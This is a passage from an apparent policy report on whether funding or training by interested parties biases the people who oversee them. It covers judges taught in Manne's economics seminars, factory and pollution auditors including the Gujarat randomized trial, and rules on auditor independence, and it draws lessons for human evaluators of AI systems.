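Federal courts assign most cases to judges at random, so two judges on the same court in the same year should get a similar mix. This makes their decisions easier to compare than doctors' prescriptions, because judges can't choose their cases. Ash and colleagues also checked that judges did not hear more economics cases after the course than before.

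The comparison is a form of difference-in-differences. Suppose one judge took the course in 1980 and a colleague on the same court took it in 1988. The colleague's decisions in the early 1980s show how the first judge's might have changed without the course. Ash and colleagues excluded judges who never attended from the main comparison because they differed from attendees from the start. Before the course, attendees used more economic language than these judges but voted against labour and environmental agencies slightly less often.

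Every judge in the comparison eventually attended, so the results depend on why they went when they did. A judge who was already turning against regulators might have signed up for that reason. Manne's admissions policy partly addresses this problem. He accepted judges in the order they applied, in part to avoid accusations that he was recruiting judges his donors wanted to reach. From 1977 to the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so later applicants had to wait for another session. When a judge attended depended partly on the length of the queue and partly on when the judge chose to apply.

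Ash and colleagues tested this in several ways. Neither the party of the president who appointed a judge nor her earlier language or votes predicted when she attended, though older judges tended to go sooner. Limiting the analysis to the years before 1987, when most sessions were full, gave similar or larger effects on language and on votes against agencies.

One check was less reassuring because it showed that judges' votes were already moving against the labour and environmental agencies in the three years before they took the course. This drift disappeared in several alternative calculations, including one that allowed each judge a separate trend. But Ash and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may have been growing more conservative anyway and that the course may have reinforced the change.

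### What the judges did differently

The table shows the main estimates from the 2024 manuscript. The second column covers the six years after the course, or about five for criminal sentences. The confidence intervals in the third column are calculated from the standard errors that Ash and colleagues report. The last column uses the attendees' decisions from all years in the data.

| Outcome | Change soon after the course | 95% confidence interval | Change over all years |
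|---|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 | +0.03 standard deviations |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +15.7 points | 2.6 to 28.8 | +17.2 points |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | +30.4 points | 4.9 to 55.9 | +5.1 points |
| Conservative votes in other cases | +5.9 points | −8.6 to 20.4 | +2.8 points |
| Votes against antitrust claims | +1.3 points | −28.9 to 31.5 | +11.9 points |
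| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6.1 points | 0.6 to 11.6 | +4.9 points |
| Length of prison sentences | +19.6% | about 0% to 43% | +7.6% |

Ash and colleagues measured language using a list of terms typical of law and economics, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". They scored how close each opinion was to that list with a computer model that places words with similar uses near each other. A rise of 0.36 standard deviations would move an opinion from the middle of the range to above about 64% of the others. The effect was stronger before 1987, when these ideas were newer to most judges, and it disappears when the comparison covers all years. Other judges may have picked up the same vocabulary elsewhere.

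The result for regulatory agencies has attracted the most attention, but its direction is more credible than its size. In the manuscript's summary statistics, judges voted against these agencies an average of 87% of the time, and future attendees started about four points below colleagues who never attended. A rise of 16 points would therefore have left attendees ruling against the agencies almost every time.

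The estimate also depends on how the votes are weighted. Ash and colleagues gave each judge's year the same weight, however many such cases she voted in that year. When they counted every vote equally, the effect fell from 15.7 points to −0.8. They attribute the difference partly to stronger effects in the early years, when the courts had fewer cases. But their estimate for the years before 1987 is 16.5 points, barely higher than for the whole period, so stronger early effects explain little of the difference. They still find a rise of about 10 points when the comparison group includes judges who never attended.

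The finding on prison is more robust. It holds when every vote or sentence is counted equally, whether or not judges who never attended are included, and after adjusting for the type of crime. However, a statistical test could not rule out that attendees' sentencing was already following a different trend before the course. Criminal law was a small part of the course, but the economists usually argued that harsher punishment deters crime, especially where few criminals are caught.

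Friedman argued in his lectures for legalizing recreational drugs. Ash and colleagues suggest that this is why the course had a weaker effect on drug sentences, for which prison use rose by 4.7 points, compared with 8.0 for other crimes. A real difference would be evidence that judges absorbed particular teachers' opinions, but both estimates are imprecise and the gap could easily be due to chance.

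The evidence is weakest on antitrust, the subject Manne had advertised to his donors. The short-run estimate, based on 313 votes, is close to zero, but its confidence interval includes very large effects in either direction. One of the eleven calculations for all years showed a clear move of 34 points against antitrust claims, while most of the others were inconclusive.

### Results that changed between versions

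The study first circulated in 2018, and people still often cite The Intercept's account of that version when making claims about the course. Several of the study's numbers have since changed a great deal.

| Result | 2018 working paper | 2024 manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up about 5 points | Up about 16 points |
| Length of prison sentences | 7% longer | 19.6% longer |
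| Judges who worked with trained colleagues | Used more economic language | Little evidence of an effect |
| Share of the rise in judicial conservatism that the course could explain | 28% to 42% | 10% |

The 2018 paper also reported that trained judges gave 20% longer sentences after 2005, when the Supreme Court freed judges from mandatory sentencing guidelines, but the 2024 manuscript's sentencing data stop in 2003. *Ideas Have Consequences*, a working paper (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2022), still listed laxer antitrust enforcement among its main findings. The abstract of the 2026 article keeps the findings on language, regulators and sentencing but mentions neither antitrust nor conservative rulings in economics cases generally.

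Estimates normally change as referees ask for new checks, but an effect that triples for the same kind of agencies probably depends heavily on the choice of comparison group and weights, so quoting any single figure is risky.

The 10% figure is a rough calculation. Ash and colleagues multiplied the five-point rise in conservative votes in economics cases by the 40% of appeals judges who took the course to get two points, a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. Since the five-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, the course's share could also be zero.

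### Was it economics or the syllabus?

Ash and colleagues argue that economics persuaded judges because it is a rigorous discipline. Judges would have seen through an obvious sales pitch, but an economist with an academic reputation to protect has to report what the analysis shows, even if it is inconvenient. A donor can still gain from paying for honest analysis. For example, if judges side with business in half of a certain kind of dispute, but economic analysis would favour business in 60%, judges who learn to follow the analysis will rule for business more often.

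Some of the evidence fits this account. Gratitude to Exxon or Ford would not have given judges a reason to send more burglars to prison. The testimony of Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, also fits. He thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", yet he said the course had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against its benefit.

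Other evidence fits less well with the idea that the course's rigour persuaded judges. They used no more statistical language afterwards, and perhaps less, so they seem to have picked up the economists' concepts without the methods for testing them. Other judges also did not cite attendees' opinions more often, as they might have if the reasoning had improved.

Critics in the 1980s called the seminars propaganda for business. They could point to the donors, the limits on liberal speakers, and the Center's annual reports, in which it promised an "objective view of economics" with "favorable implications for private property and free markets". Ash and colleagues agree that the course was slanted but stress that everything it taught was within mainstream economics. They add that a course based on newer research would be quite different. Naidu told The Intercept that judges taught law and economics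 in 2018 would come away with "a different policy view" from those taught in the 1970s. Here he comes close to conceding that the choice of material mattered, not just the rigour of the discipline.

The study cannot show how much the syllabus mattered, because every judge who attended received the same package. Its estimates measure the combined effect of Manne's syllabus, distinguished teachers, a beach hotel, two or three weeks with like-minded colleagues, and the material and invitations to further events that the Center sent afterwards. Isolating the effect of the syllabus would require a second course, equally demanding and with equally eminent teachers, that spent as much time on pollution and employers' power over wages as Manne's did on the costs of regulation. If judges assigned at random to the two courses changed in the same direction, the likely cause would be economics itself,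 and if they changed in different directions, it would be the syllabus.

Donor influence would be easier to test. Researchers could check whether trained judges became more favourable to the companies that had paid for the course than to similar companies that had not. Ash and colleagues did not do this, so they leave open whether the donors benefited. Their results would look the same if the judges had never heard of the donors, and most of the judges who spoke to the Post apparently had not.

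Teaching a school of thought also differs from promoting a product. The similar blood pressure drugs in Bowman and Pearle's survey provided a benchmark, but there is none for rulings against an environmental agency. A judge who starts ruling against the agency more often may have become biased, or she may have started to notice costs she used to ignore, and people who disagree about regulation will disagree about which it was.

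Competition between funders also protects doctors better than it protects judges. The maker of Procardia had good reason to pay for a course to counter one funded by the maker of Cardizem, a rival drug. But Exxon and Ford both gain from judges who are sceptical of regulators, so neither would pay for a course that countered that scepticism. Rival AI companies can share interests in the same way.

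A judge's school of thought can also spread further than a doctor's preference for a drug, because other judges have to follow precedents. Judges who had taken the course wrote the lead opinion in 28,720 appeals cases between 1976 and 2005, and later appeals decisions cited those opinions more than 300,000 times. One of these judges, Grady Jolly, said that Manne's courses had given him "a sound theoretical and rational structure" for his decisions. In 1993 he rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan that would have made local companies pay for a new water supply after the groundwater was polluted. Other courts have cited his opinion over 200 times, though he might have ruled the same way without the course.

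### What judges must disclose about free seminars

The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, has never banned privately funded seminars. It adopted a disclosure rule in September 2006, effective January 2007. One reason it went no further, according to the current text in U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, is that the courts' own training body, the Federal Judicial Center, "does not and likely never will" have the resources to teach every judge what she needs. The Conference also thought that nobody should limit judges' access to knowledge.

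The rule requires an organization that offers to pay a judge's travel, food or lodging for an educational programme to first tell the courts' administrative office the dates, place, topics, speakers and sources of funding. It applies above a threshold, which is $525 from January 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *FAQs*. The judge must check that the organization has filed its disclosure before accepting, and must report attending within 30 days of the seminar. Both reports stay online for three years. State and local bar associations, the National Judicial College and some other professional bodies are exempt.

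A typical report covers one judge's trip to Maui, Hawaii, from June 26 to July 1, 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of West Virginia's *Privately Funded Seminar Disclosure Report* names the judge, Gina Groh, and the host, George Mason University's Global Antitrust Institute. It lists the speakers and their topics, which include supply and demand and competition in digital markets. A lawyer with an antitrust case before Judge Groh could learn quite a lot from it about what she had been taught.

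Finding out who paid is harder. Organizations must list donors who gave money for the particular seminar or for educating judges, but not the amounts. If the money comes from the organization's general funds, it can name itself as the source. A company that gave the host university $5 million for general purposes would therefore not appear on the list, although one that gave $5,000 for a seminar would. The rule also sets no requirements for content, such as who may choose the speakers, so it has nothing like the firewalls in accredited medical courses.

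Critics say judges have not always complied. The year after the Conference adopted the rule, the advocacy group Judicial Watch complained that judges had "completely ignored" it. Salon asked in the headline of *Judge Cannon's secret right-wing getaway* (2024) why the public had not known about a federal judge's seminar trip. Supreme Court justices do not have to file a report within a month of a free trip, according to *Broken Records* (Roth, 2026), a report for the campaign group Fix the Court. Their annual disclosures need not include what the flights and hotels cost.

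Sponsored seminars continued despite disclosure. Roll Call's *Corporations, Pro-business Nonprofits Foot Bill for Judicial Seminars* (2013) reported that federal judges had attended more than 100 of them in four and a half years. The most frequent sponsors were conservative foundations, multinational oil companies and a drug maker. Fix the Court's *Letter on luxury judicial seminars* (2023) counted 22 judges who had reported attending a single seminar on originalism, a conservative approach to the constitution. It was held in Sarasota, Florida, nearly 1,000 miles from the Georgetown University centre that ran it.

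These counts include no figures from before 2007, so they do not show whether the rule reduced attendance, and they do not cover rulings. The Manne study does not show the rule's effect either, because the course it examined ended more than eight years before the rule took effect. A judge also has less reason than a doctor listed in Open Payments to worry about how disclosure looks, since her report goes offline after three years and shows that a university paid for her to study economics.

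### The Global Antitrust Institute

George Mason University still teaches economics to judges. Its Global Antitrust Institute, part of the Antonin Scalia Law School, focuses on competition law and also trains competition officials, the government staff who investigate monopolies, cartels and mergers. In October 2023 the institute and the Law and Economics Center, which had run Manne's course, held a new programme for judges on digital markets.

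Large technology companies are among the group's funders. The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) found, from records obtained under Virginia's freedom-of-information law, that nearly 60 American federal judges had attended the group's antitrust seminars over several years, in locations including Hawaii, Portugal, Florence, Madrid and the Napa Valley. Many of these judges were overseeing major antitrust cases by the time the article appeared.

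By its own count, the Global Antitrust Institute has taught more than 250 foreign judges and more than 230 foreign enforcement officials. It points out that over a hundred countries and regions now have competition laws, and says it aims for more "economically-informed" decisions. Its courses last about five days. In *GAI Economics Institute for Competition Law Judges*, the announcement of a 2022 course in Europe, the institute told judges that they needed no previous knowledge of economics or antitrust.

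A judge who has never studied a merger will struggle to follow the expert witnesses, which is a good argument for the courses. The Global Antitrust Institute can also offer teachers whom a small country's competition agency could never afford. According to the institute, they include former heads of both American antitrust agencies and a former chief economist of one of them. The concern is that students with so little background are also the least likely to notice what a course leaves out.

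Competition officials resemble AI evaluators more closely than judges do. Judges wait for cases to reach them and hear both sides. An official decides which companies to investigate and what to ask them for, and she can close a case without a public hearing. If a course taught her that digital markets usually correct themselves, she might never open an investigation that would have proved her wrong.

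People can also move between the institute and companies with a stake in its subject. Qualcomm, a large maker of mobile phone chips, hired the institute's director, Koren Wong-Ervin, according to a trade-press item, Competition Policy International's *US*. Such moves are common among antitrust specialists and are not evidence that anyone slanted a course, but they mean that the person choosing the syllabus may later work for a company that the students will investigate.

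The institute publishes how many people it has taught, but not what they did afterwards. The nearest outcome data come from older courses. Ash and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, which found that judges with training in law and economics were less likely to see their antitrust decisions appealed. These judges may have made fewer mistakes, or their decisions may have given large companies less to appeal against. Wright taught at the Maui seminar that Judge Groh attended. Ash and colleagues also mention a 2017 study in which utility regulators set prices more in line with standard financial theory after taking a finance course, so training can change officials' decisions as well as judges'.

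Researchers could now repeat the Manne study with the American judges, since the Virginia records identify who attended, but the results would probably be inconclusive. Ash and colleagues had several hundred judges and nearly three decades of appeals after the first course, and still could not tell whether the course had changed antitrust rulings. A new study would have far fewer cases, from sixty judges over a few recent years. To study foreign officials, researchers would also need to know which investigations an agency had considered and dropped, which few agencies publish.

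## Financial, factory and pollution auditors who depend on the firms they inspect

Federal judges keep their posts and salaries even if they rule against a company that paid for their course. Private auditors have less security, because the company they inspect usually chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. Illinois will put AI auditors in the same position in 2028, when large developers must start hiring their own auditors. Researchers have studied this dependence among auditors of company accounts, factories and pollution, and in one case they could check whether the auditors' reports were accurate.

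### Teaching auditors to be sceptical

Auditing standards require professional scepticism, a questioning attitude towards what the client says and the evidence it provides. Joe Brazel, an accounting professor at NC State University, described it as having "the smarts to identify red flags, and the guts to investigate them" (NC State University, 2021). The evidence that training helps auditors identify red flags is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more willing to investigate.

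In *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015) taught junior auditors a two-step method for investigating figures that look wrong. Suppose a company's sales rose by a fifth but its delivery costs did not rise at all. An auditor using this method first lists as many explanations as she can. The company may have found a cheaper carrier, for example, or invented some of the sales. She then evaluates each one and discards those that could not be right.

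One group learned both steps, another learned only to list explanations, and a control group learned neither. Auditors who learned only to list explanations came up with more and better ones. Those who learned both steps did better still and were more likely to choose the correct explanation.

Even a brief prompt can make auditors more sceptical. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) summarizes several experiments from 2015. In one, by Bauer, auditors became more sceptical after thinking about their profession's norms and values. Kadous and Zhou got a similar result by prompting auditors to think about their interest in the work itself, which also improved their judgment on complex tasks. Wolfe and colleagues found that auditors were more sceptical when they thought intuitively than when they thought analytically. This seems at odds with Plumlee and colleagues' deliberate method,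 although the two experiments measured different things.

Auditors in such experiments work on made-up cases and have no client to lose. In practice, Brazel said, investigating a red flag can push an audit over budget, delay other work and strain relations with the client, and most red flags turn out to have innocent explanations. If one flag in 20 leads to fraud, a junior auditor who investigates all 20 will find no fraud in 19 of them, and a supervisor who judges her by results will think she wastes time.

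Brazel and his colleagues asked 127 experienced auditors to evaluate a junior who had correctly spotted a warning sign of fraud and investigated it properly, though there was no fraud. According to NC State University, the researchers also surveyed the auditors about their personality, training and experience. Workplace culture was linked to whether the auditors rewarded the junior's scepticism, so a course may achieve little if trainees return to an office that discourages what it taught.

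Some international accounting firms have tried to train scepticism directly. *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, by Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, describes how these firms responded to concerns from the US audit regulator by giving staff a questionnaire that measures how sceptical a person generally is, telling them their scores, and urging low scorers to be more sceptical. If managers at the same firm mark juniors down for going over budget, the juniors get contradictory messages and will probably follow the one that affects their promotion.

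These experiments show that a course can make auditors better at finding explanations, but none compared training from a neutral teacher with training from the company under audit. A client that ran such a course could favour itself by teaching many innocent explanations for odd figures, all of them genuine, and spending little time on those that involve wrongdoing.

### Accounting firms in the university classroom

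The large accounting firms have helped shape university accounting courses for decades. In 1989 the heads of the eight largest firms published a joint paper on what graduates should be able to do, and the firms pledged up to $4 million to help universities change their courses. Deloitte's foundation supplies lecturers with case studies, and EY offers them free teaching materials. In 2016 KPMG launched master's degrees in accounting and data analytics with Ohio State and Villanova universities and funded students who were expected to join the firm.

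Audit firms employ the scrutineers and are not the companies under scrutiny. They have good reason to want competent graduates, since missing a fraud can lead to expensive lawsuits. But they earn their fees from the companies they audit, so they also have an interest in how much checking graduates consider reasonable. A case study might teach students to resolve a disputed accounting question by discussing it with the client's managers, without covering when an auditor should resign.

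Nobody seems to have tested whether graduates of courses with more of this material find fewer faults or give clients the benefit of the doubt more often. Such a study would be harder than the one on Manne's judges. So many universities use firms' materials that similar students who had not used them would be difficult to find, and students choose both their university and their employer.

### What factory auditors wrote down

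In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) mentions the fire as a reason to study factory auditors, whom clothing and electronics brands rely on to check their suppliers.

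Short and colleagues obtained the records of one of the world's largest factory-auditing companies. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, about 70% of them in China. The auditors checked for child labour, forced labour, underpayment, blocked fire exits and similar problems, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

Some factories are much worse than others, so Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory. They also adjusted for how many times the factory had been audited, because factories tend to fix problems between visits. The average number of violations fell from 9.1 at a factory's first audit in the data to 5.4 at its third. The table gives the main results, with approximate confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

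| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −0.55 | −0.88 to −0.21 |
| A team member had audited the factory before | −0.28 | −0.53 to −0.02 |
| Each extra in-house training course taken by the best-trained member | +0.14 | +0.05 to +0.23 |
| Buyer had trained the whole team, instead of none of it | −0.09 | −0.36 to +0.18 |
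| A team member had a graduate degree | +0.18 | −0.13 to +0.48 |
| All-female team, instead of all-male | +0.35 | +0.16 to +0.54 |

The in-house courses taught practical skills, such as how to interpret national labour laws and how to spot a doctored payroll. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would record about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no clear difference. The predicted number of violations also rose with experience, from 6.1 when the longest-serving member had two years at the company to 6.7 at six years, then levelled off.

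When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid. Offsetting that difference would take about four training courses, and the best-trained member of the average team had taken only two or three. The payment result remained statistically significant when Short and colleagues looked only at teams of two or more auditors, and when they left out each factory's first audit. The results for training courses and for returning auditors lost significance in both checks.

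The company did not assign auditors or payers at random. It told Short and colleagues that it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, and that buyers usually decided who would pay. In interviews, nobody suggested that the choice of payer depended on how badly a factory behaved. But a buyer that pays for its own audits may also care more about the results and tell auditors to be thorough, so payment may not be the only cause.

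No one checked the audits independently, so a longer list of violations is not necessarily more accurate. A well-trained auditor might record trivial faults that an equally good colleague would ignore. Short and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only violations that auditors interpret the same way in every country and industry. Even so, the study covers only the violations auditors recorded, and it is unknown how many they missed.

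Training by buyers does not appear to have made auditors much more lenient, since the confidence interval excludes a drop of more than about 0.4 violations. However, the buyers were customers relying on the audit, so their nearest equivalent in AI would be a hospital that trains the people who check the software it buys. The study does not test the equivalent of vendor training, which would be training by the factories.

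### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers overcame the problem of unknown faults by sending a second team to measure the same chimneys and drains as the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. The trial involved 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

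Gujarat had required private pollution audits since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured a fixed list of pollutants and sent a report to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed an inaccurate report.

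But nobody trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues left about half the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
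- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

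Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made repeat checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The most striking results were for fine particles from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, including 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The repeat checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

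A reading just under the limit is convenient to invent because it keeps the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously clean. The table shows results for all pollutants combined, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
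| **Gap** | **28.8 points** | **5.4 points** |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 36.7% | 17.9% |
| Just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| **Gap** | **27.0 points** | **8.5 points** |

The reforms therefore cut false reports that plants were within the limit by about four-fifths, and the excess of readings just below the limit by about two-thirds. Some false reporting continued. For fine particles, 39% of auditors' readings at reformed plants were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

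In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, which makes it possible to rule out that the reforms merely attracted more honest firms. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at a reformed plant than at a plant that had hired it directly. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the repeat checks, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, because far fewer readings had a matching check.

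For anyone who trains evaluators, the trial's most important result is that the audit firms had the same qualifications and expertise at both kinds of plant but reported differently depending on who hired and checked them. More training in how to measure pollution would not have helped at plants where they were not bothering to measure it.

### What happened to the pollution

Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and Duflo and colleagues found no significant change in air pollution.

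The proportion of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them remained over the limit. This fits the regulator's pattern of penalties, which put the worst polluters at the greatest risk once auditors reported honestly. The regulator closed plants, or threatened to, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits of AI systems would also do little if regulators ignored the findings.

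The size of the fall depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought these readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations. They tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but warned that these figures rested on strong assumptions.

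The trial tested the four reforms together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Some probably depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor work, even if every auditor earned the same fee.

The accuracy bonus may have raised reported pollution at reformed plants, which jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonus began, while it hardly changed elsewhere. But every auditor at a reformed plant became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial. Duflo and colleagues also cautioned that two years may be too short to reveal other problems, such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them.

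The state made random assignment permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. J-PAL, the research network Duflo and her colleagues belong to, adds that plants pay a fixed price for their audits. The researchers raised the money for the trial's pool themselves, so the trial did not test whether polluters would tolerate paying for honest audits over many years. This limitation matters for AI because proposals for pooled funding there would take the money from developers.

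### Bias without dishonesty

Auditors who invent readings know they are lying, but Don Moore, one of the researchers behind the coin-jar experiment, thinks that most biased auditors do not know they are biased. In *Conflicts of interest and the case of auditor independence* (2006), Moore and three colleagues argued that pressure to favour a client builds so gradually that honest professionals do not notice how far it has shifted their judgment, a process they called "moral seduction".

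An auditor can favor a client without ever deciding to mislead anyone. Suppose she has to judge whether a company's estimate of its unpaid bills is reasonable. The rules allow a range, and the company's figure is near the edge of it. She likes the finance director and doesn't want to lose the account, so she looks a little harder for reasons to accept the figure than to reject it. She finds some and approves it. The next year the figure is slightly worse, but rejecting it would mean admitting that she had been too generous before.

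If this account is right, threats of punishment will do little, since people who believe they are being honest do not expect to be caught. Ethics training is weak for a similar reason, because an auditor can sincerely agree about the need for independence and think the warnings apply to someone else. Moore and his colleagues therefore wanted to remove the dependence itself. The theory fits well with the doctors who accepted trips to resorts and were sure that their prescribing would not change.

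Short and colleagues' finding on return visits fits this explanation too, but it also fits another. Auditors may record fewer violations on a second visit because they have come to like the managers, or because they look again at what they checked last time and miss other problems. Short and colleagues consider both explanations and cannot tell them apart, but sending a different auditor would help in either case.

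The Gujarat trial is poor evidence for moral seduction. Many audits there were priced below the cost of the measurements they were supposed to contain, which looks more like fabrication than self-deception. Reports improved when the auditors' pay depended on accuracy. A bonus might also reduce unconscious bias, by giving people a reason to check their own judgment. But the simplest explanation is that many auditors knew the truth, or knew how to find it, and reported it once this paid better.

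Both could easily happen in AI evaluation. An evaluator who reports a test she never ran is doing what some Gujarat auditors did, and running the test could expose her. Deciding whether a safeguard is "adequate" is more like judging the unpaid bills. A second evaluator's disagreement would not prove the first wrong, and two evaluators taught by the same vendor might well agree because of that teaching.

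### Limits on what auditors can sell

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and another $27 million for consulting and other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars accounting firms from selling bookkeeping, financial computer system design, internal auditing and certain other services to companies whose accounts they audit. They can still sell these companies tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.

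The reasoning is that a firm will hesitate to upset an audit client that also buys its consulting, and will not want to find fault with a computer system it designed. The Act also makes the lead partner on an audit hand over after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a top financial job at the client, the accounting firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. California's equivalent rule for AI auditors lasts only as long as the audit.

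The evidence for the ban on services is weaker than its fame suggests. *Auditor independence, non-audit services, and restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not, using fees from 1995 to 2000. Companies that paid their auditor more for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, both of which the Act later banned, were not significantly more likely to issue corrections. Fees for a miscellaneous category of other services had some link with corrections. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax services, which the Act still permits, were less likely to issue corrections.

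Short and colleagues list this study among those that found auditors more lenient towards paying clients, but its results are mixed. They are also only correlations, and a well-run company may buy more tax advice and make fewer mistakes for reasons unrelated to its auditor. Comparing accounts before and after 2002 would not settle the question either, because the Act also created a body to oversee auditors of public companies, with powers to investigate and fine them, and any improvement could be due to that body.

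Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal was not adopted. Duflo and colleagues also describe a study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two credit-rating agencies, one paid by those companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

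### From the fee to the syllabus

Nearly all of this evidence concerns who pays auditors, who chooses them and who checks their work. None of it measures what happens when the inspected company writes the auditors' curriculum, and there is reason to think the effect would be different.

A client that pays its auditor has power over each new report. Auditors in Gujarat knew that a plant could drop them for reporting too much pollution. A training course ends before the auditor's first inspection, and the vendor cannot take back what it taught. The strongest pressure in the Gujarat trial would therefore not apply to an evaluator who once took a vendor's free course and no longer depends on the vendor. It could apply to an evaluator who must keep renewing the vendor's certificate or who needs its free credits to continue working.

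A syllabus can cause errors that the Gujarat reforms would not have caught. The official form listed which pollutants to measure, and both the auditors and the people who checked them worked from that list. If it had left out a dangerous chemical, they could all have done honest, accurate work without anyone finding it. A vendor that writes the course for AI evaluators similarly influences what they test for. If every available evaluator had learned from a course that left something out, assigning them at random and paying them independently would not fix the omission.

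The method of repeat checks applies to AI better than the results do. A regulator could send a second evaluator, trained elsewhere, to test the same version of an AI model, and then compare their findings. If evaluators who had taken a vendor's course regularly missed faults in its products that others caught, that would be direct evidence about the course. The regulator would have to secure access for the second evaluator, since outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the company's help.

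### Keeping the teacher away from the exam

ISO/IEC 17024 deals with training directly. It is an international standard for organizations that certify the skills of people such as welders or auditors. Its 2012 edition treats offering both training and certification within the same legal entity as a threat to impartiality. It allows the combination, but the organization has to show that its certification is independent of its training.

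A certification body must not suggest that taking its own course makes certification easier or cheaper, or make that course compulsory if an equivalent one exists. A teacher generally has to wait two years before examining someone she has taught. The standard also requires the people who develop a certification scheme, including what candidates must know, to represent the interested parties fairly, without any one interest dominating.

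These rules address a conflict of interest. An organization that sells a course wants its students to pass, because a high pass rate attracts more students. A teacher may also write exam questions that favor her own phrasing, so candidates who learned the subject elsewhere do worse even if they know it just as well. But no study seems to have compared the later work of people certified under the standard with that of people certified by their own teachers, so the case for the rules rests on reasoning and research into other conflicts of interest.

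India has recently combined the two roles on a large scale. Its national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 create a profession of certified environment auditors and assign them to projects at random, much as Gujarat does. A single designated agency will examine and register auditors, monitor their performance and organize their training, according to both Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (a commentary by two law students) and Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

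The agency does not run the factories its auditors will inspect, so it has no product to protect. It has a milder conflict of interest, because it organizes the auditors' courses and decides who passes, but should also report if those auditors turn out to be poorly trained. An outside examiner would help.

An outside examiner would help less when the vendor sets the syllabus. Suppose a vendor writes a course and an independent body sets the exam, but takes its topics from the vendor's textbook. The exam could be fair to every candidate and still never cover a weakness that the textbook leaves out. The rule against a dominant interest is meant to prevent this, but it works only if some of the participants know what is missing. For a new product, everyone who knows may work for the vendor. Cloud providers that issue certificates in their own products have this problem even if they keep their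 teachers away from the exam.

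## Cloud and AI providers' courses for cloud auditors and public officials

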